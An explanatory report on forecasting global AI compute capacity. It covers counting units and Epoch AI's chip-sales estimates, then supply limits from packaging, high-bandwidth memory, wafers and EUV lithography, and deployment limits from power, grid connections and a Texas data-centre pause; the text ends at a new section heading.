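# Forecasting AI compute capacity under scenarios for efficiency, demand and supply

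## What a forecast of AI compute counts

AI compute is the processing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American chip designer Nvidia provide over 60% of the total. Google and Amazon also design chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Operators mount the chips in servers, connect the servers and house them in data centres, which supply power and cooling. Some chips do training, the long calculation that turns text and other data into a working model, while others do inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

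A forecast of AI compute estimates how much computing capacity for AI will exist at a later date, and often its price and who will hold it. Two forecasters can agree about every factory and power station and still publish figures that differ threefold, because one counts chips sold and the other counts data centers in operation.

### Four units

The most common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform each second and divides it by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

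A chip running a language model often falls short of its specified peak speed because it is limited by memory rather than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview includes a November 2026 estimate that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x.

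Gigawatts (GW) measure the electrical power that the hardware draws. Chip power is the number of chips times the maximum sustained draw of each. Facility power covers the whole data centre, including servers, networking and cooling, and Epoch AI puts it at roughly twice chip power.

A figure in dollars can mean the purchase price of the chips or the full capital cost of a site. Epoch AI puts Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 700,000 H100e, 1.1 GW and $35 billion. The million or so chips there cost Amazon perhaps $4,000 each, or $4 billion in all. Buildings and networks are expensive, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two estimates value the hardware on different bases.

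Tokens per second measure service capacity. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Of the four units, this one is closest to what customers buy but also the least stable. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, all serving one large open model. The model could write about 20 billion tokens a second when requests were 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when they were 128,000 tokens long.

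The units also disagree about growth. Epoch AI published a chip-by-chip table in January 2026, and adding up Nvidia's rows for two quarters a year apart gives this:

| Nvidia AI chips sold | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 |
| H100e | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.9 |
| Chip power | 0.66 GW | 1.27 GW | 1.9 |
| Purchase cost | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.7 |

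Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier, but they had nearly three times the processing speed. Counting only the chips would have suggested that growth had stopped.

### The stock equation

The installed stock is all the AI chips in existence at a date. Forecasts of it rest on one piece of bookkeeping, here in H100e:

*stock next year = stock this year − retirements + (chips shipped × average performance per chip)*

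Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that the stock had tripled during the year. The stock therefore began 2025 at a little under 7 million H100e and grew by about 13 million.

Additions to AI compute and the total stock grow at different rates. The most quoted figure, 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7x to 4.1x), comes from a trend line that Epoch AI fitted to the H100e sold in each quarter. It is a growth rate for additions, although Epoch's own summary applies it to total capacity. It also averages over two quite different periods. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions grew roughly 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, which means a doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically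 significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Over five years, annual additions would grow about 390-fold at 3.3x a year but about 98-fold at 2.5x.

When growth in annual additions slows, growth in the stock slows with a delay. If additions grew 2.5x in 2026, from 13 million H100e in 2025 to 33 million, the stock would rise 2.7x to about 53 million. If additions grew 2.5x again in 2027, the stock would rise about 2.6x.

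Epoch AI leaves out the retirement term, which makes little difference for now. A chip probably lasts three to six years, and in a stock that triples every year, chips more than four years old hold about 1% of the capacity. If the stock grew at a steady 1.25x a year, they would hold about 40%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's place in AI, has growth slowing to 1.25x a year by 2031, so long-range forecasts cannot leave out retirement.

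### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip makers do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from other evidence, using a different method for each company. The *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes these methods.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and it totaled $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025. The researchers divide that revenue among chip models, mostly using the company's remarks to investors, and then divide each part by an average price taken from press and analyst reports. They could check the result against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model puts revenue from those chips at about $126 billion, roughly a quarter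 more. Rounding, and revenue from complete servers, may explain the gap. Those chips are the best-documented product line, so the estimates for the others are probably no more precise.

The estimate for AMD uses the same method but involves more guesswork, since AMD reports its AI chips and its ordinary server processors together. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and the manufacturing orders. Broadcom's accounts and investor calls imply that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. To convert that spending into a number of chips, You and colleagues estimate what each model costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin of about 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. They estimate that a TPUv7 sells for about $12,000. One research firm had put the price at $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50% more chips.

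For Amazon, satellite images and company statements point to about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses that serve the AI developer Anthropic. The researchers judge that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they combine outside estimates that differ widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips and the US Commerce Department projected 200,000, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

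The uncertainty ranges come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which the researchers repeatedly draw each uncertain input at random from its plausible range. They report the median and the range that holds 90% of the results. In most of these ranges, the top is about twice the bottom, or 1.5x either side of the median. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, whose rows in the January table have no range. The database covers only these five makers, which account for the large majority of world capacity, so its total is a slight undercount.

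Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a total of more than 15 million H100e, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. The later figure of 20 million by the end of 2025 is consistent with this, because the January data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October, and Epoch now puts sales up to the end of September at about 16 million. The database has grown since and was last updated on 24 November 2026. According to Epoch AI's recent work, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of what all five makers had sold by the end of 2025.

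### Sold, running, owned and used

Epoch AI counts a chip when its vendor books the revenue. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Owners*, that happens on delivery to the immediate customer. This customer may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chip. Assembly, shipping and installation follow. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

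Operational capacity, the part of the stock that is powered and working, lags behind sales. Epoch AI estimates it from total sales as of one or two quarters earlier. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The gap is large because the stock is growing quickly. If the stock grew 25% a year, a one-quarter delay would leave only about 5% of it not yet running.

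The compute a company owns can differ from the compute it uses. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so by its count OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owns very little compute but uses a great deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI's use in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

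That estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosed power, which roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year match Nvidia's sales mix for that year, and it allows for the power that each server draws. Because newer chips do more work per watt, estimated compute in H100e roughly quadrupled each year, growing about 17x over the two years while power grew 9.5x.

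### China's share and the world's gigawatts

Two disputes that look like disagreements about the world turn out to be largely about units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031, China's share is 11.5%. Both figures draw on Epoch's ownership data. The difference comes from the chips, as Epoch AI's specifications and prices show:

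| Chip | H100e per chip | Chip power (watts) | Watts per H100e | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 700 | 25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 475 | 14,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 | 910 | 26,100 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 400 | 2,670 | 80,200 |

The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia cut down to meet American export rules. Huawei's best chip in wide use in 2025 needed nearly twice the power of a B200 for the same peak speed. For both shares to hold, the average Chinese-owned chip must draw about two and a half times as much power per H100e as the average chip elsewhere, which is plausible given the table. H100e is a better guide than gigawatts to how large a model a country could train, but gigawatts suit questions about electricity grids.

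The 5% figure also leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a customs-based estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 is in China. This is a third way of counting, based on where chips ended up instead of which companies bought them.

Two world totals for early 2026 also differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI gave over 10 GW in January, and Europe 2031 gives about 30 GW for the start of the year. Epoch's figure is chip power for 15 million H100e, or about 0.67 kilowatts each, while Europe 2031's is data centre capacity. At Epoch's rate, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would need about 13 GW, or about 27 GW when doubled to cover whole facilities. The gap is larger if only chips that were actually running are counted, since 16 million H100e would need only about 21 GW.

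### Forecasts, scenarios and sensitivity cases

A forecast is a claim about what its maker expects to happen, and later events can prove it wrong. A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, which its maker need not think likely. A sensitivity case reruns a forecast with one group of assumptions changed, to show how much the result depends on them.

Published work mixes forecasts, scenarios and sensitivity cases. Europe 2031 has a default scenario that is effectively a forecast, in which world capacity reaches about 370 GW by 2031 and Europe holds slightly more than 5% of it. An alternative ending gives Europe 15% but keeps the world total the same, on the argument that chip factories already run close to their limit wherever the chips go. Although it is written as a narrative, this ending works much like a sensitivity case on European policy.

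If the stock is 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and additions grow 2.5x in the next year, the stock equation gives 53 million at the end of 2026. It gives 47 million if additions grow 2x and 60 million if they grow 3x. These large changes in the growth rate change the 2026 stock by 12 or 13%, and the effect compounds in later years.

The rest of this report returns to three such changes: faster efficiency gains, slower growth in demand and faster hardware expansion. Better chips raise average performance, so H100e can grow while gigawatts stay constant. Better software increases the number of tokens each H100e can deliver, which the equation does not include. Demand affects the equation indirectly, through prices and orders, which change how many chips makers ship and how long owners keep old ones, usually after a delay. Faster hardware expansion raises shipments directly until another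 input, such as electricity, becomes the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits growth.

Efficiency gains also increase demand by making tokens cheaper, an effect known as rebound. A scenario that assumes faster efficiency gains but holds demand fixed will therefore understate how much compute people want.

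## How chip production limits the growth of supply

Forecasting the shipments term in the stock equation largely means forecasting how quickly a handful of companies can expand production. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on both.

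### The AI Futures production model

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 alongside its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates the total processing speed of the AI chips made each year. It multiplies the chips' total area, measured in H100-sized units, by their average processing speed per unit of area.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
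| Chip area made (H100-sized chips) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e made in the year | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Installed stock at year end (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The figures up to 2024 are estimates, and the later ones are forecasts. Dean expects chip area to grow about 1.65x a year and speed per unit of area about 1.35x a year. Together these give growth of 2.23x a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25x. At that rate, a stock of 10 million H100e in March 2025 would reach about 100 million by the end of 2027.

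The 2.25x growth rate applies to annual additions, but it is also a good approximation for the total stock. Additions in 2024 made up 59% of the stock, close to the 56% share at which additions and stock grow at the same rate.

Dean takes the 1.35x annual gain in chip efficiency from Epoch AI's historical trend and checks it against Nvidia's product plans. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the B200 2,500 trillion, and Dean projects 6,000 trillion for the coming Rubin chip. That is a sixfold gain in three years, but the Rubin chip has about 2.4 times the silicon area of an H100, so the gain per unit of area is 2.5x, or 1.35x a year. Most of the expected gain from the B200 to Rubin comes from TSMC's move to smaller transistors, which Dean estimates contributes a 1.7x gain.

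Dean's forecast for 2027 makes one assumption from outside chip manufacturing, that AI systems will help design specialised inference chips that year. This raises speed per unit of area to 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2. Without that help, output in 2027 would be 55 million H100e rather than 60 million, so the headline forecast of 100 million depends little on the scenario's rapid AI progress.

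### Wafers, packaging and memory

Chip factories, or fabs, build chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Dean did not expect a wafer shortage before 2028. In 2023, AI chips took at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced families of manufacturing processes, N5 and N3, and some of those lines reportedly ran at only 70% of capacity. Dean estimated that AI chips would need no more than about 40% of N5 and N3 capacity by 2027, even if AI chip production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity. Four doublings from 3% give 48%, but TSMC was adding about 15% to capacity each year, which would lower the share to about 27%. Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip area from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027.

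After a wafer is made, advanced packaging joins each processor to its memory with very dense wiring. Most AI chips use a TSMC technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC reportedly expanded CoWoS capacity 2.5x between 2023 and 2024 and planned growth of 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat its plan and double capacity every year. But newer packages are harder to make, so more of them fail and production lines need refitting. Dean divided the growth by 1.2 to allow for this, which gives about 1.65x a year.

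High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that can feed data to a processor much faster than ordinary memory. SK Hynix makes about 60% of it. Makers reportedly expanded HBM production 2.5x in 2024, and SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6x a year after that. Dean again assumes 2x growth a year and divides it by 1.2, because stacks are growing from 8 layers to 12 and then 16.

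The two deductions are judgements. Without them, chip area would grow 2x a year and H100e output 2.7x, a difference that compounds to a factor of 1.7 over three years.

A finished AI chip needs a processor, a package and memory in roughly fixed proportions, so output follows whichever is scarcest:

*chips finished = the smallest of (chips that the wafers allow, chips that the packaging lines allow, chips that the memory allows)*

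Wafers beyond the number that packaging and memory supply can support become unfinished stock. In Dean's forecast, packaging and memory grow at the same rate, so doubling the growth of only one would produce no additional chips.

### Why EUV lithography may become the limit

Lithography prints a chip's circuits onto a wafer. A machine shines light through a stencil, called a mask, onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and repeats this for each layer of the chip. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes machines that can print with it at commercial scale. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million. Inside, a laser hits each droplet of tin three times to make it emit the light, and about 18 mirrors focus it. The parts that hold the mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration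 of gravity, and they must stay aligned to less than a nanometre.

Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, converted these machines into gigawatts. Patel founded the research firm SemiAnalysis. His gigawatts measure IT load, the power that servers draw, which leaves out cooling and electrical losses. The calculation runs as follows:

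- One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory.
- Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year.
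- Two million passes therefore need about 3.5 machines.

Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, against roughly $50 billion for the data centre that their output fills.

Fabs had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the time of the interview. Patel expected ASML to build about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them were used only for AI chips and their memory, they could supply 200 GW a year.

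Patel expects EUV to become the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029, mainly because the other limits are easier to lift. Builders can finish a data centre in less than a year, and packaging is a much simpler process than making the chips. AI chip designers could also expand by taking over capacity that had served phones and personal computers, but Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and Patel thinks little of that capacity is left to take. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, cannot expand quickly. It relies on specialists such as the German optics firm Zeiss, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people work on the machines' mirrors. ASML also assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months.

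The interviewer pointed out that AI companies had already found ways around earlier bottlenecks, and suggested returning to 7-nanometre fabs, which can work without EUV. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 has about a third of the raw speed of an early Blackwell chip, but Patel answered that raw speed understates the gap. Large models run across many chips, data moves far more slowly between chips than within them, and weaker chips have to exchange more of it. On two large open models running at 100 tokens a second, he put the difference between the H100's generation and Blackwell at about 20x, even though TSMC makes both on the same generation of process. Designers can therefore gain a lot without smaller transistors, and some of those gains would carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel thinks older fabs might return if compute became valuable enough, but probably not on a large scale.

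A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is that his estimate ignores improvements to the machines. ASML has raised their throughput rapidly and expects more powerful light sources. A 20% gain across 700 machines would add as much capacity as 140 new machines. Memory makers also hope to stack the cells inside each memory chip by around 2030, which would store many more bits for each EUV pass. The ceiling is also in gigawatts, so H100e can still grow beneath it if chips deliver more compute per watt.

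### The Europe 2031 total and its check

Europe 2031 starts from the AI Futures forecast and lowers it. The April 2025 model, extended to 2030, projected 435 GW of AI data centre capacity. Reaching that from Dean's 62 GW at the end of 2027 would require growth of about 1.9x a year, which is hard to reconcile with Dean's view that growth in chip area would fall to 1.25x.

In Europe 2031, annual growth in AI power capacity slows from 3.4x in the past to about 2.2x in 2026 and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. If capacity starts at 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and annual growth falls smoothly from 2.2x to 1.25x over five years, it grows about 12.5-fold to roughly 375 GW, close to the published 373 GW. The world would then add about 35 GW in 2026, a peak of about 90 GW in 2029 and about 75 GW in 2030.

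The final 1.25x matches Dean's rate for the years after 2027, but it is more cautious because it applies to power, while Dean's rate applies to chip area. In Dean's table, the data centre power behind each H100-sized piece of silicon rises about 1.2x a year from 2025 to 2027. At that rate, area growth of 1.25x would mean power growth of about 1.5x.

Europe 2031 checks its forecast total against the capacity of EUV lithography machines. Building on Patel's estimate, it assumes about 700 machines by 2031 and calculates that they could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards if used only for AI. Using half of their time for AI would give 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the forecast needs.

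The margin is wider than this suggests, but also less certain. About 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so only about 343 GW has to come from new production. Patel's gigawatts also exclude cooling and electrical losses, which add 20 to 30%, while the 30 GW starting point describes whole data centres. After both corrections, AI would need only about a third of EUV time. But the assumption that AI could get half may be generous. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) cites an estimate by Enverus, an energy data company, that AI used 20 to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the forecast for 2031 would be slightly too high to be feasible.

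### Enverus's lower estimate

Enverus's base case is that the world will make 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, up from 1.2 GW in 2023, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. These appear to be gigawatts of chip power, because Dean's figure of 2 million H100e for 2023, at 700 watts each, comes to 1.4 GW, close to Enverus's number for that year. Europe 2031 implies 75 GW for 2030, but that covers whole facilities. Halving it to count only the chips gives about 37 GW, just above the top of Enverus's range. Europe 2031's forecast is therefore about 1.5 times Enverus's base case, although the published numbers differ by a factor of three.

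Patel's calculation agrees with Europe 2031. If 700 machines spend 30% of their time on AI chips, they can supply 60 GW of IT load a year, or about 37 GW of chips. If Enverus uses the same AI share, it must expect fewer machines or assume that each gigawatt needs more passes.

The lower estimate, 25 GW in 2030, also implies an abrupt slowdown. Epoch AI's count of 13 million H100e sold in 2025 corresponds to roughly 7 to 9 GW of chips. Reaching 25 GW from there takes average growth of about 1.25x a year, and even if output no more than doubles in 2026, growth must then fall to about 1.1x a year. Enverus published its estimate on 2 June 2026, six weeks before ASML announced a large expansion. Enverus's base case now looks low, but the upper end of its range remains plausible.

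### The state of supply in late 2026

The clearest shortage is in memory. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Patel traces it to 2023, when memory makers lost money and stopped building fabs. Prices rose sharply only after AI models began to handle much longer texts, which takes more memory. Makers then started building again, but a fab takes about two years, so they will have little new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028.

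Until then, AI companies can gain memory mainly by taking it from phones and computers, which in Patel's account still use more than half of the supply. Each bit of high-bandwidth memory they gain means three to four fewer bits of ordinary memory, because a wafer of high-bandwidth memory holds only a quarter to a third as many bits. Ordinary memory is not a good substitute in AI chips because it moves data much more slowly. Along the same length of chip edge, a stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, and ordinary memory moves at most about 0.13.

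Packaging capacity is also short. At TSMC's investor conference on 15 October 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company still could not fully meet demand for its CoWoS packaging despite large expansions every year (NOWnews, *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*, 2026). TSMC also plans a larger version for 2028 that would hold up to 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory and cover 14 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once (周, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, 2026). The largest now in volume production covers 5.5 times that area, and more than 98% of those packages work. Dean's deduction for difficulty assumed some loss from such increases in size, but this yield suggests that the loss has so far been small.

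TSMC is expanding its wafer production. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), the company will invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and expects to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It is also converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. NOWnews lists new 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan that should start volume production in the first halves of 2027 and 2028, a second fab in Arizona due in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan due in 2028.

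ASML's plans have changed the most. In July, ASML (2026) said that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, would raise capacity by 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. According to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026), these increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel had expected ASML to reach that level only around 2030. Reuters' *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) described the news as a relief to the AI industry.

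Three months later, ASML told investors that two increases of 30% would not satisfy its customers and that it was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) adds that some customers already want to order for 2030. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, in line with its annual target. Memory makers accounted for 46% of its equipment revenue, which confirms that they have begun to expand.

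### Working through a rapid expansion

Suppose that governments and AI companies decided to expand production as fast as possible. They would run into the limits roughly in this order:

| Limit | When it restricts output | What relieves it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Already in 2026 | More CoWoS lines | Less than for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | To at least the end of 2027 | New memory fabs, less memory for phones and PCs | About two years for a fab |
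| Advanced wafers | 2026 to 2028 | New 3-nanometre fabs, conversion of 5-nanometre lines | Two to three years for a fab |
| EUV machines | From 2028 or 2029 | More machines, faster machines, a larger share for AI | Several years, because suppliers must expand first |

Packaging and memory limit supply first, and expanding only one of them adds little supply. Once both grow faster, AI chips use up the spare wafer capacity in Dean's forecast sooner than Dean expected. New fabs relieve that shortage, but every new fab needs EUV machines. Memory fabs need them too, so relieving the memory shortage brings the EUV limit closer. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI compute requires 2 million EUV passes, nearly half of them for memory and 5-nanometre chips.

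Suppose the aim is to raise AI chip production by 2030 to 50 GW a year above the current path, measured as IT load. By Patel's figures, this would take about 2.75 million more 3-nanometre wafers a year, 8.5 million more memory wafers and 175 more EUV machines.

The machines are the hardest part of chip production to expand. Because they last ten years or more, the total stock responds slowly to new orders. If ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there, the world will have about 755 by the end of 2030, only about 55 more than Patel expected. If ASML instead keeps expanding by 30% a year, it will make about 185 in 2030, nearly three times as many as in 2026. Even then, the total would be about 865, which is 165 more than Patel expected but still just short of the target, and many of those machines would arrive too late to make chips in 2030.

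Shifting existing EUV machines to AI chips would raise supply faster than adding machines. If AI's share of EUV time rose from 30% to 50%, the 700 machines that Patel expected could supply another 40 GW of AI chips a year, but phones, computers and other products would lose more than a quarter of their EUV time. Enverus doubts that this will happen on a large scale, because chip makers have already committed their advanced capacity to other customers, and it expects most growth to come from additional machines. Patel finds such a shift more plausible in memory, where he already sees phone makers cutting output. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, TSMC does not plan to adopt High-NA, a more advanced type of EUV machine, until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

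Companies have to start work on these limits in almost the reverse of the order in which the shortages appear. Packaging is short today, but TSMC can add lines in the time it takes to build a fab. To produce chips throughout 2030, a fab must be under construction by 2027 and receive its EUV machines during 2029. ASML's suppliers therefore need to expand their workshops in 2026 or 2027, while the visible shortage is still in memory and packaging.

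Suppliers hesitate to expand capacity because they bear the loss if demand falls. Patel describes a chain in which each company builds slightly less than its customers ask for, and memory makers are still cautious after the 2023 downturn. Long-term contracts make suppliers more willing to expand. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that chip makers were speeding up construction because their customers were signing more of these contracts. The contracts do not guarantee that chips can run on arrival, because the chips also need space in a data centre with power.

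## How power, construction and finance limit what gets switched on

After a chip leaves the factory, a manufacturer must build it into a server, and technicians must install the server in a data centre, connect it to thousands of others and test the whole system. Before the chip can do any work, the building also needs cooling, as well as electricity from the grid or on-site generators, and someone must have paid for all of it.

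### The lag between sale and use

Epoch AI allows for one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its use. With a one-quarter delay, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e would be running at the end of 2025, and with a two-quarter delay, about 12 million. The difference is about 5 GW of facility power.

Nearly the same result follows from the growth rate of the stock:

*running stock = installed stock ÷ (annual growth factor)^(lag in years)*

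When the stock triples every year, a one-quarter lag divides it by 3^0.25, or 1.32, which gives 15 million, and a two-quarter lag divides it by 1.73, which gives 11.5 million.

A constant lag delays running capacity by a few months without slowing its growth, but a lengthening lag does slow it. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, the installed stock will reach about 53 million H100e at the end of the year. With a one-quarter lag, about 41 million of those would be running, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. If the lag stretched to two quarters during the year, only about 32 million would be running, twice as many as a year earlier, even though makers had shipped the same number of chips.

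By late 2025 CoreWeave was installing chips within weeks, so a longer delay would more likely come from unfinished or unpowered data halls.

### What satellites show

The IEA uses satellite images to follow the construction of large sites designed for AI. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026) covered 21 sites in the United States with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW. Their floor space and estimated capacity had tripled in 18 months, bringing capacity to a little over 6 GW.

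The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, covers 93 sites. Their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, from under 2 GW (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026) to 17 GW in September 2026, and it would reach about 50 GW if developers complete them all (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). That is about 3.2x a year, close to the 3.4x that Europe 2031 gives for past growth in all AI power capacity.

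These figures describe buildings, which operators fill with servers gradually. For the 21 American sites, the IEA estimated capacity from finished floor space. The 17 GW is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the 93 sites can run than to a measure of the power they draw. It also covers only part of the world's AI capacity, since the chips running at the end of 2025 already needed about 21 GW. The remaining chips are in older, smaller or mixed-use data centres.

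The remaining 33 GW would take less than a year to build if the sites kept growing tenfold every two years, and nearly three years if they kept adding about 12 GW a year, as they probably did in the last twelve months. Satellite evidence is therefore quite informative about 2027 and 2028 but much less so about 2030, because developers may not yet have broken ground on many of the sites that will open then.

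### Grid connections and the Texas pause

Building a data centre is often quicker than getting power to it. Some very large data centres take one to five years to build, and new transmission lines can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware. The IEA says transformers take two to three years on average to be delivered, and the wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions.

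Before connecting a large user, a grid operator studies whether the local network can carry the extra load and what upgrades it would need. This process has become overloaded. In the Canadian province of Alberta, data centre developers requested 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator responded with a temporary cap of 1.2 GW.

The largest queue for which the IEA gives figures is in Texas. Large users had asked the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for about 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW in January 2026. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that requests had reached 474 GW by August, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record hourly demand is 91 GW, set on 22 July 2026 (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center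 Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres' finances, power and water use, and effects on their neighbours, and told regulators not to connect new ones until the audit was finished. The same day, ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It also postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power it could allocate to each large project. On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. These cover air pollution, so the order also affected developers who planned to burn gas on site instead of connecting to the grid.

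Texas resumed environmental permits on 16 November, but the grid pause appears to still be in force, since ERCOT had published no notice lifting it by 28 November. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them on 17 December. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

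The halt could last well into 2027. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The pause has already added more than three months to the deployment lag for a site that was ready to start in August.

### Generating power on site

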